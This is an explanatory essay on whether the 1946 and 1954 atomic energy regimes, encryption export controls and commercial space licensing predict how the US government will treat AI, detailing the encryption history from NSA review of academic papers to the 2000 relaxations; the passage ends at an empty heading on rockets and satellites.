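# Encryption, Commercial Space and Nuclear Weapons as Precedents for US Government Treatment of AI, 2020–2026

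## Which past technologies are compared with AI, and why does the choice matter?

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), people look to earlier technologies as precedents for how governments will or should treat AI. They cite the atomic bomb most often. The United States built it in secret during the Second World War, and in 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on the materials, the plants and most of the knowledge. Two other American technologies also began as military concerns but later became businesses: encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, and commercial space, in which private firms build and run rockets and satellites.

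People use precedents both to recommend policies and to predict them, and often slide from one to the other. They might recommend international inspectors for AI because inspection of nuclear plants worked tolerably well. Or they might predict that Washington will take control of AI once it becomes powerful enough, because it took control of atomic energy within a year of Hiroshima. These uses need to be kept apart because governments sometimes adopt bad policies. For about two decades the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, even though, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), the determined users who most worried the security agencies could get it anyway. Someone who expected in 1980 that the controls would leak would have been right, but would have been wrong to infer that the government would therefore not bother with them.

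A forecaster's expectations depend heavily on the choice of precedent. Someone who reasons from the nuclear precedent of 1946 expects the government to own the most powerful AI systems and keep the knowledge behind them secret. Someone who reasons from encryption expects a long dispute over exports but no restrictions on domestic use. Someone who reasons from commercial space expects private companies to need federal permission for particular risky activities and to sell a good deal to the government. Another possibility is the ordinary-industry baseline, in which Washington treats AI like any other commercially important technology with military uses and no special precedent is needed to explain its policy.

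### What Congress did with the atom

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five members and made it the exclusive owner of all plants that produced fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The AEC also took ownership of all fissionable material, including any produced in future. Private owners received compensation and could, with permission, keep the material on their premises. The rules were looser for raw uranium and thorium. Private owners could still own the ore, but they needed a licence to transfer or export it after it was mined.

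The AEC could hire companies to run its plants, under frequent inspection, and Congress told it to support outside research and to distribute material for that purpose. But companies could not enter the atomic business on their own account. In principle, the AEC could license civilian uses, but only after it had reported to Congress on each kind of use and ninety days of session had passed. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), the official history of the present nuclear regulator, describes the result as "a virtual Government monopoly" with no room for private commercial use. Congress also revoked existing patents on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, again with compensation.

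The second half of the regime controlled information. Congress defined a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the AEC decided it could safely publish. Access required an FBI investigation. A court could impose death or life imprisonment for passing the data on with intent to injure the United States, if the jury recommended it.

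Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data needs no such decision. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these rules, explains that information fitting the definition is "born classified", or secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without government money or documents. In principle, a physicist could produce Restricted Data at home and have no right to possess it. Officials have rarely applied the rule this strictly. In 1950 the AEC got *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against the magazine *The Progressive* over a hydrogen-bomb article, then dropped the case when much the same information was published elsewhere. That is the only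 time it has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply.

Two facts about the origins of this secrecy matter for any comparison with AI. First, scientists started it themselves. In 1940, before the United States had entered the war and without any government order, American physicists were already withholding papers on nuclear fission, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Second, almost all the information Congress legislated on had arisen inside a government project, and for years afterwards most new atomic information arose in AEC facilities. The "born classified" rule was workable largely because the government already controlled the places where the information was produced. Other military technology came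 largely from private firms hoping to sell to the government, and it became secret only if someone acted to make it so.

Eight years later Congress reversed course with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let private firms own and run reactors under an AEC licence. Walker and Wellock trace the reversal to the same Cold War rivalry that had produced the monopoly, because officials now feared that Britain and, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian reactors. American companies had also told Congress that they could make no progress without the data. A commercial licence lasted up to forty years, and no company under foreign ownership or control could hold one. A firm first obtained a construction permit based on a safety analysis, then an operating licence once the AEC found that the finished plant met its safety requirements. By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies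 had announced plans to build reactors.

The government kept some control. It owned the nuclear fuel, which utilities in effect borrowed, until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could take the fuel back or order the operation of a licensed plant. The new law also kept the category of Restricted Data but made it easier to release. The AEC had been allowed to publish only what would not adversely affect the common defence and security, but could now publish whatever posed no "undue risk" to them.

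Treating AI "like nuclear technology" can mean two very different things. It can mean the 1954 arrangement, in which private owners needed a federal licence and a safety review, or the 1946 one, in which the state owned the key materials and plants and the law kept the knowledge secret. The 1954 arrangement has much in common with how the government now handles rocket launches. If it counted as the nuclear precedent, almost any licensing of AI would confirm the comparison and almost nothing could refute it. The 1946 combination of state ownership and legal secrecy set nuclear technology apart, so it is the nuclear precedent in the strict sense and the version worth testing.

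### Encryption, space and the export rules

Encryption was almost entirely a government activity until the 1970s. When companies and academics took it up, the US government controlled its export as a munition but left Americans free to use it at home, and by 2000 it had lifted most of the restrictions. In commercial space, private firms own the rockets and satellites, but they need a federal licence for each launch or series of launches, mainly to protect the public and national security. The government also controls exports and awards large contracts.

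Export law is central to both histories and to much of the argument about AI. The United States has two main systems for controlling exports, and an export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The State Department keeps the Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). According to Shipping Solutions, a firm that sells export software, these rules cover goods and services designed for military purposes, including weapons, munitions and satellites. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the less strict system, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for goods with both civilian and military uses. Which system covers an item is partly a policy choice. Some spacecraft, for instance, come under the Commerce controls, and *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* has a special provision for transferring control of them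 to foreigners.

Under US export control law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, as BIS explains in *What is a deemed export?*. *Deemed exports*, from the University of Nevada, Reno, attributes the rule to the fact that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens, green card holders or certain protected people, such as refugees. Under the Commerce Department's rules, it applies to technology and source code, which humans write and read, but not to object code, which computers execute.

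The State Department's ITAR has a parallel but stricter rule, though it doesn't use the same name, that covers disclosing technical data to a foreign person anywhere. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the Commerce rules consider a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas ITAR counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident. Showing a controlled design to an engineer who was born in China and is now a Canadian citizen would therefore be an export to Canada under the Commerce rules, but to both Canada and China under ITAR. An AI company with foreign researchers would run into either rule inside its own offices, before it had shipped anything.

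A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. Some writers also include danger in the definition. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, follows a usage in which frontier AI means highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's help.

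Developers release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights and host the model for customers to use over the internet, which lets them refuse a customer or withdraw the service. Or they can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, and nobody can recall those weights once thousands of people have copied them. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make this point against the nuclear analogy in *AI and the A-bomb*, and add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on their own data).

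### Who has compared AI with what

Calls for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes around the world, became common in 2023. In Senate testimony that May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent for regulating technology, according to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, proposed an equivalent agency for AI. Altman also suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American agency that regulates reactor operation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide.

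These proposals are for inspectors and licences, not for government ownership of the laboratories, and both model institutions date from after 1954, by which time the domestic monopoly had ended. The closest proposal to the 1946 approach, which Hatz lists among the ideas in circulation, is a government-led AI effort like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Prominent support for nuclear-style regulation of AI is therefore weak evidence that the United States will follow the nuclear precedent in the strict sense.

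Critics of the nuclear analogy have mostly objected to it as a guide to policy. Klyman and Piliero, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue that AI development is spread over too many firms and countries for governments to control. They also argue that AI has no equivalent of the line between a power reactor and a bomb programme, since the same system that helps a chemist find a drug might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They prefer the precedents of cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, where governments agreed to limit how they used a technology they could not contain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, adds that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is close to all or nothing, because even one crude bomb transforms a country's standing, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with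 its performance. The commentary allows an exception if some future superintelligence gave its creator a lasting lead. This exception matters a lot for forecasting, because a government that believed in such a lead would have much the same motive as Congress had in 1946.

The two critiques disagree about computer chips. Klyman and Piliero consider them the one important similarity between nuclear weapons and AI, because advanced models need advanced chips just as bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are finite physical inputs that few can obtain. AI Frontiers rejects the comparison because smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can do more with fewer chips. Some of the scholars Hatz reviews take a middle position. They apply the nuclear logic of controlling a scarce input to AI, but grant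 that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation, and that releasing trained weights has no real nuclear parallel.

Some of these objections assume that peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology were easy to tell apart. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, questions this. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between the two lay, and diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it. The debates of 1946 support her, and they suggest that the lack of a clear civilian category gave Congress a reason to impose broader restrictions. Legislators adopted such sweeping secrecy partly because they thought that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act tried to leave basic science free, but it failed because nobody could say where basic science stopped.

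The only objection that also applies to forecasting is about who owns the technology. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. In 1946 Congress mostly had to keep nuclear technology that the army already held. To bring AI under government ownership, it would have to take a working industry from its shareholders and pay for it, which is a far larger step, though not impossible.

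Vermeer, in a study for the research organisation RAND, considers four technologies as precedents for AI: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to apply parts of their governance to AI, and he compares them on the features that seem to have determined how well each was governed.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
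|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The nuclear and encryption columns differ only in the last two rows. By this comparison, whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or encryption depends on what it costs to build and whether there is something physical to control. A frontier model is closer to nuclear weapons during training, which needs very large numbers of specialised chips, but closer to encryption once it is finished, because it is then a file. Vermeer's scenarios are similar, though he does not use those terms. If AI stays expensive, dangerous and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, something like nuclear governance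 may suit it. If dangerous models become easy to make on ordinary computers, he would look to genetic engineering, where researchers in the 1970s voluntarily paused certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules.

Vermeer treats encryption as a warning. Controls on it set national security against American business interests, made the industry lose trust in the government and left weak products in use for years, so he urges policymakers to be cautious about repeating them. His report advises against relying on any scheme that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights. Commercial space is not among his four cases, which is odd because its mix of private ownership, dangerous hardware and military interest closely resembles the AI industry.

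The fullest survey of the nuclear comparison is by Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Few of the writers want to copy a nuclear institution whole. Most of those who discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, including the agency's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Hatz's main finding is that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and examples of what to avoid. It also makes ambitious proposals respectable, because serious people in the 1940s proposed putting atomic energy under an international body.

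That list does not include predicting what a government will do, partly because Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. Even so, a reader who wanted to know what Washington will do next would find a great deal about what it should do instead. Several authors acknowledge how little one case can prove. Hatz notes that Toby Ord, a philosopher, warns that history cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed postwar plans for international control, point to the problem of a sample of one. Adding encryption and space brings the sample to only three, but the three regimes differ enough that an event can be evidence for one precedent and against another.

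Those events have to be American because US law created all three regimes and most of the leading AI firms are in the United States, where Congress and federal agencies have direct authority over them. Other governments have started from other models. The European Union's AI Act, as Hatz observes, draws on risk management from product-safety law. Even a precedent with a good record in the United States would therefore be a poor guide to EU policy.

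## How did encryption go from a controlled munition to an ordinary product?

After the Second World War the United States put all encryption, whatever its purpose, on the Munitions List. A company selling a cipher machine abroad needed a separate State Department licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), commercial sellers found this difficult because approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would take to buy even a major system. Manufacturers who sold through resellers also frequently did not know who the final customer was.

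The State Department could also refuse a licence without considering whether the refusal would be effective. Commerce Department officials had to weigh foreign availability, the argument that a control is pointless or harmful when buyers can get an equivalent abroad, but the munitions law made no allowance for it. State Department officials barred exports they judged militarily unwise even when a foreign competitor was ready to fill the order.

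The State Department relied for technical advice on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. Hardly anyone else was qualified to give that advice. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the NSA largely controlled policy and knowledge in the field until the 1970s. A small commercial market existed, but the government kept the most advanced techniques classified.

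Congress never required Americans to get a licence to use encryption at home, and Diffie and Landau write that such laws appeared unattainable. But the export rules still affected what Americans could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Its designers had to build encryption into a product from the start, and a second, stronger version for the home market cost extra and showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Strong encryption therefore became scarce in products sold at home too.

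### The dispute with academic cryptographers

Two developments in the 1970s ended the NSA's near-monopoly on encryption expertise. One was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a single cipher for sensitive but unclassified federal data. The National Bureau of Standards chose a design from IBM and issued it as the standard in 1977, after the NSA had suggested changes. Academics suspected that the NSA had weakened the design. The National Research Council concluded that cutting the key from 128 bits to 56 clearly did weaken it, but that some of the other changes strengthened it against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about. The government recommended DES for domestic use while restricting its export, and businesses adopted it widely. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

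The other development came from Stanford, where Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. In the new system each person has a pair of linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the published key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it, so strangers can communicate securely without arranging anything first. (This is the same Diffie who later wrote the history with Landau. He opposed the controls, and their account should be read with that in mind.)

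In July 1977, as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, was preparing a symposium with several papers on the new methods, a letter warned that the authors and the society might face prosecution under the arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) recounts that the writer, Joseph Meyer, signed as an ordinary member and gave only a home address, but was found to work for the NSA. His legal theory resembled the deemed-export rule, in that giving a talk in the United States might count as an export if foreigners could hear it. The society went ahead with the symposium. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them, and the government took no action. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

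The government had more power over inventors, because a 1951 law allowed the Patent Office to forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later he received an order threatening a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The Patent Office gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order covering a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both cases caused an uproar, and officials withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

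Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in the month of Meyer's letter, first sought new legal powers. The agency's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptologic information for up to five years, and anyone who disobeyed could be imprisoned. The bill made no progress because both Congress and the Carter White House wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over commerce. Inman then appealed to the public. In *The NSA Perspective on Telecommunications Protection in the Nongovernmental Sector* (Inman 1979), he warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology would seriously damage the government's ability to intercept foreign messages and protect its own.

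This was the closest that encryption policy came to the nuclear precedent. Diffie and Landau describe it as a dramatically failed attempt to gain the "born classified" control that the government claimed over atomic information. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) also saw the connection at the time, and dealt with patent secrecy, public cryptography and atomic Restricted Data in a single report. But unlike the atomic secrets of 1946, the new cryptography research came from outside the government, from Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and IBM.

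Some of that research did depend on federal money, and the NSA tried to use this as leverage. In 1980 it reviewed grant proposals sent to the National Science Foundation by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA public-key system. The NSA told the foundation that publishing the probable results would harm national security, and offered to fund the work itself, which would have let it review the research for secrecy. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography. Adleman's grant from the foundation required researchers to hold back any results that might need classification while officials examined them, for up to sixty days. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a substitute. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, but only at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment.

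The lasting settlement was voluntary. The American Council on Education, a university association, formed a nine-member study group that included the NSA's general counsel. The group considered and rejected compulsory review of papers before publication, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Instead, it proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain any objection as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could ask for a ruling from five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

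By 1982, Wallerstein reports, the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers and found a problem in two, both of which it settled with the authors. The National Research Council found the review system still running in 1996, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. The NSA was less happy with it, because a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit other sciences. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than a hundred papers a year, and a single agency understood the subject well enough to judge the papers.

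### How long is a safe key?

The government had failed to control research but still had the export rules, and it needed a way to tell harmless ciphers from dangerous ones. It used key length, an approach Diffie and Landau compare to sorting guns by calibre, with small arms open to civilians and artillery reserved for armies. Key length never worked well as a dividing line, because a cipher strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough for a top-secret message.

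A key is a string of bits (binary digits). If a cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try possible keys until one works. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. Searching for a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as long as searching for a 40-bit key. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the work by 2⁷², or nearly 5 × 10²¹. The table shows how long it would take to try every key at 88 billion keys a second, the speed a purpose-built machine reached in 1998. On average, the search would find the key in half that time.

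| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

These figures apply to ciphers that use one shared secret key. Public-key systems need much longer keys for the same strength, so the export rules had separate limits for them, such as 512 bits.

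The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two approved RSA algorithms, with keys of no more than 40 bits, got faster export approval. According to Diffie and Landau, an ordinary personal computer of the time could find such a key in a month or so, which was poor protection for business plans or personnel records. But the NSA could tolerate even this weak encryption only as long as few people used it, because its interception equipment had to select messages for recording in a fraction of a second and could not do that if too many were scrambled.

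For years officials also maintained that 56-bit DES was safe, or that breaking a single message would take months on networks of computers worth many millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, set out to prove them wrong, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998). In less than a year, and for under $250,000, it built a machine solely to guess DES keys. In July 1998 the machine won a public code-breaking contest by finding the key in 56 hours. It was somewhat lucky, since at the speed EFF reported it had to try only about a quarter of the possible keys, but trying them all would have taken less than ten days. In January 1999, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers connected over the internet broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

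### PGP and the Clipper chip

Limits on key length worked only if there was a seller to apply them to. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It went up on the internet in June 1991 and soon spread around the world. The government criminally investigated Zimmermann for violating the Arms Export Control Act. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann 2021), he recalls that the investigation made PGP more popular. He also recalls that a retired NSA official later said the agency was particularly worried that the published source code would teach many other people to write such programs.

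The government dropped the case in early 1996 without explaining why. Diffie and Landau suspect the reason was that MIT Press had printed the entire source code of PGP as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government had not challenged its right to do so. A prosecutor would have had to persuade a jury that Zimmermann had committed a crime by releasing electronically what a university press could legally mail abroad. Their explanation is a guess, but the export rules did treat printed and electronic source code differently, and continued to do so for years.

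Meanwhile the government tried to make strong encryption available that it could still read. In 1992 AT&T announced plans for an encrypted telephone that used DES. The White House responded on 16 April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could build into telephones. The chip used Skipjack, a classified NSA algorithm with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could recover the key and listen in.

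Almost everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a federal standard in February 1994. Companies were free to ignore the standard, and few besides AT&T, which put the chip in its telephone, adopted it. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a telephone whose keys the US government held, so the chip was hard to sell even for firms that had no objection to wiretaps. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from the think tank New America that strongly favours encryption, says the plan was finally defeated by a flaw that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found in May 1994.

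Clipper was the government's most ambitious attempt to influence encryption inside the United States, but the government still did not forbid alternatives. It relied on federal purchasing, an official standard and the promise of easier exports. When the chip failed, officials offered companies the same bargain for software, now called "key recovery". Under a plan announced in the autumn of 1996, firms could export 56-bit DES fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop products whose keys the authorities could recover. The government dropped that condition before the two years were up.

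### The move to Commerce and the court cases

In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department export controls. In a memorandum printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), he cited the growing civilian use of encryption to protect private data and the economic importance of the market. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, carried out the move in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Items specially designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

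The move to Commerce changed less than it seemed to. Commerce's rules normally took into account whether comparable products were available abroad, but *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) suspended those provisions for encryption. Clinton declared that exports could harm national security even when foreign equivalents existed, and that the facts about foreign availability were too sensitive for courts or the public to examine. Commerce officials could still consider foreign availability, but did not have to. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote in licensing disputes. According to Diffie and Landau, State Department staff moved to Commerce to do the work, so exporters expected much the same treatment.

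Clinton's order also stated that the government controlled encryption software because of what it did, rather than because of any information it conveyed. This was an answer to a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program. He sued the government in February 1995, arguing that the export rules violated the First Amendment right to free speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the sequence of rulings that followed.

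In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss Bernstein's case and held that source code was speech. That December she ruled that the State Department's licensing scheme lacked adequate procedural safeguards and was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government had just moved encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge the new rules as well. In August 1997 Patel struck those down too and barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish the program, but she soon suspended the order while the government appealed.

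On 6 May 1999 a divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel held that the controls violated the First Amendment as applied to encryption source code, and that the court could not separate the source code controls from those on other encryption products. If that ruling had stood, it would have endangered the whole scheme. But on 30 September the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion. The rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its rules again in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to Judge Patel, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein had no standing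 to challenge the relaxed rules.

The other important case produced a narrower appeals ruling, which survived. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The trial court ruled for the government because it considered source code mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) wrote for the court that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

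The Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export controls. The chief judge accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in free speech, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rules would directly reduce it. The evidence did not settle this, so the court returned the case to the trial judge to consider the amended rules. As a result, no surviving appeals decision holds that the encryption controls were unconstitutional, and neither court had reason to consider whether its reasoning would cover something like AI model weights.

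### The relaxations of 1998 and 2000

In September 1998 the government announced that it would allow freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits. It published the rule on 31 December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Correction to Encryption Items* (1999). By then EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit key, and customers abroad wanted 128-bit keys. Also in December, the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to stop controlling mass-market products of up to 64 bits. The agreement implied that members would control anything stronger, but each country kept its own discretion.

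The real change came a year later, on 16 September 1999, when the White House announced that it would largely stop using key length to decide what companies could export. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put this into effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, a company could sell encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, and it could ship after thirty days unless officials objected. It could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Anyone could put free source code on the internet after emailing the bureau a copy or its web address. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) added that American computer companies no longer needed an export licence for foreign employees in the United States to work on encryption, which removed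 most of the deemed-export problem.

Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and they still could not sell to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The definition of "retail" excluded products meant to protect large communications networks, which, as Diffie and Landau point out, are the main target of American interception. In October the Bureau of Export Administration's further *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the thirty-day wait and the special treatment of government customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

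Much of that structure remains. Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, but companies export most commercial products under a standing exception, though some products require a review first or reports to BIS. For an ordinary software company, complying is now mostly paperwork. Companies may still need a licence to sell certain network equipment and specialised products to foreign governments, or to export to embargoed countries. Military encryption has always stayed on the Munitions List.

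### Why did the government give way?

Pressure from industry, applied through Congress, best explains the timing. Members began introducing bills to loosen the controls in 1996, but none came close to the votes needed to override a promised veto. In 1999 the Security and Freedom through Encryption bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to a vote when the White House announced much the same policy. Diffie and Landau argue that the administration acted first to keep control from passing to Congress, since officials can rewrite a regulation more easily than a statute. They add that Vice President Al Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. IBM, Sun, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and the bank Citigroup were among those who sent the Bureau of Export Administration comments on the January rule.

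Congress had become more interested in cryptography because the internet had made encryption necessary for shopping, banking and company networks. By the mid-1990s, experts were projecting billions of dollars in lost sales, according to Kehl and colleagues. A National Research Council committee had also undermined the claim that secret evidence justified the controls. Thirteen of its sixteen members held security clearances and many had worked in government, yet the committee concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended making DES products easy to export. Its advice had no visible effect for two years, which suggests that a good argument was not enough without commercial pressure.

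Foreign availability, the explanation that industry preferred, had far more effect as a complaint about lost business than as an argument that controls could not work. That argument was that anyone could buy strong encryption abroad or download PGP, but the government did not need to keep encryption from every determined user. It wanted to delay the day when ordinary messages were encrypted by default, and Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, judge that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It was therefore not irrational for Clinton to reject the argument in 1996. The government did respond to foreign competition. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised to act if the European Union let its companies export more freely. European ministers did so in June, and the White House matched them on 17 July.

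The European decision was partly a reaction to American spying. A 1999 report for the European Parliament had described Echelon, an interception network run by the United States and other English-speaking countries, as targeting commercial communications. Governments including Denmark, which had no controls, and France, which had strict ones, then agreed that they needed encryption to protect themselves. This ended the unity that the United States thought it had secured through the Wassenaar Arrangement a few months earlier.

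The courts probably mattered more for source code than for commercial products. The government changed its rules twice while Bernstein was winning, and each change made the case harder to pursue. Diffie and Landau believe that officials feared a Supreme Court ruling that the controls on source code were unconstitutional. The January 2000 rule largely freed code that people gave away, which is what a government trying to avoid that ruling would do. The White House was also under legal pressure when it announced its broader retreat, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion, but the effect of that pressure is hard to separate from that of the bill then moving through the House. Open-source software was also difficult to control in practice, because loose groups of programmers in many countries wrote it and there was no single manufacturer to license.

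The least certain point is how much the NSA's other means of collecting intelligence allowed it to give way. The administration had publicly defended the controls by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Diffie and Landau argue that this steered its proposals towards what the police wanted, which was access to particular messages with a court order, and away from the broad, invisible interception that the NSA relied on. The agency then lost enthusiasm for the fight. The police had also gained from a 1994 law that let the government make telephone companies build wiretapping into their networks. The rules of 2000 kept the licences that mattered most for foreign intelligence. Kehl and colleagues note that disclosures in 2013 showed the NSA had been working directly to weaken internet security for its own spying, but that does not prove that officials were counting on such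 methods in 1999.

The government also had a reason to want looser export rules. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but they needed it to be secure. As long as the rules discouraged companies from building in strong encryption, the Pentagon had to keep paying for custom products.

The new policy held after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. The dispute returned in 2014, after Apple and Google announced that their phones would encrypt data by default. James Comey, the director of the FBI, asked Congress to require companies to keep a way for investigators with a warrant to access the data. He was repeating the old argument for key escrow, now applied to products that hundreds of millions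 of people already used.

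## How does the United States control rockets and satellites that private firms run?

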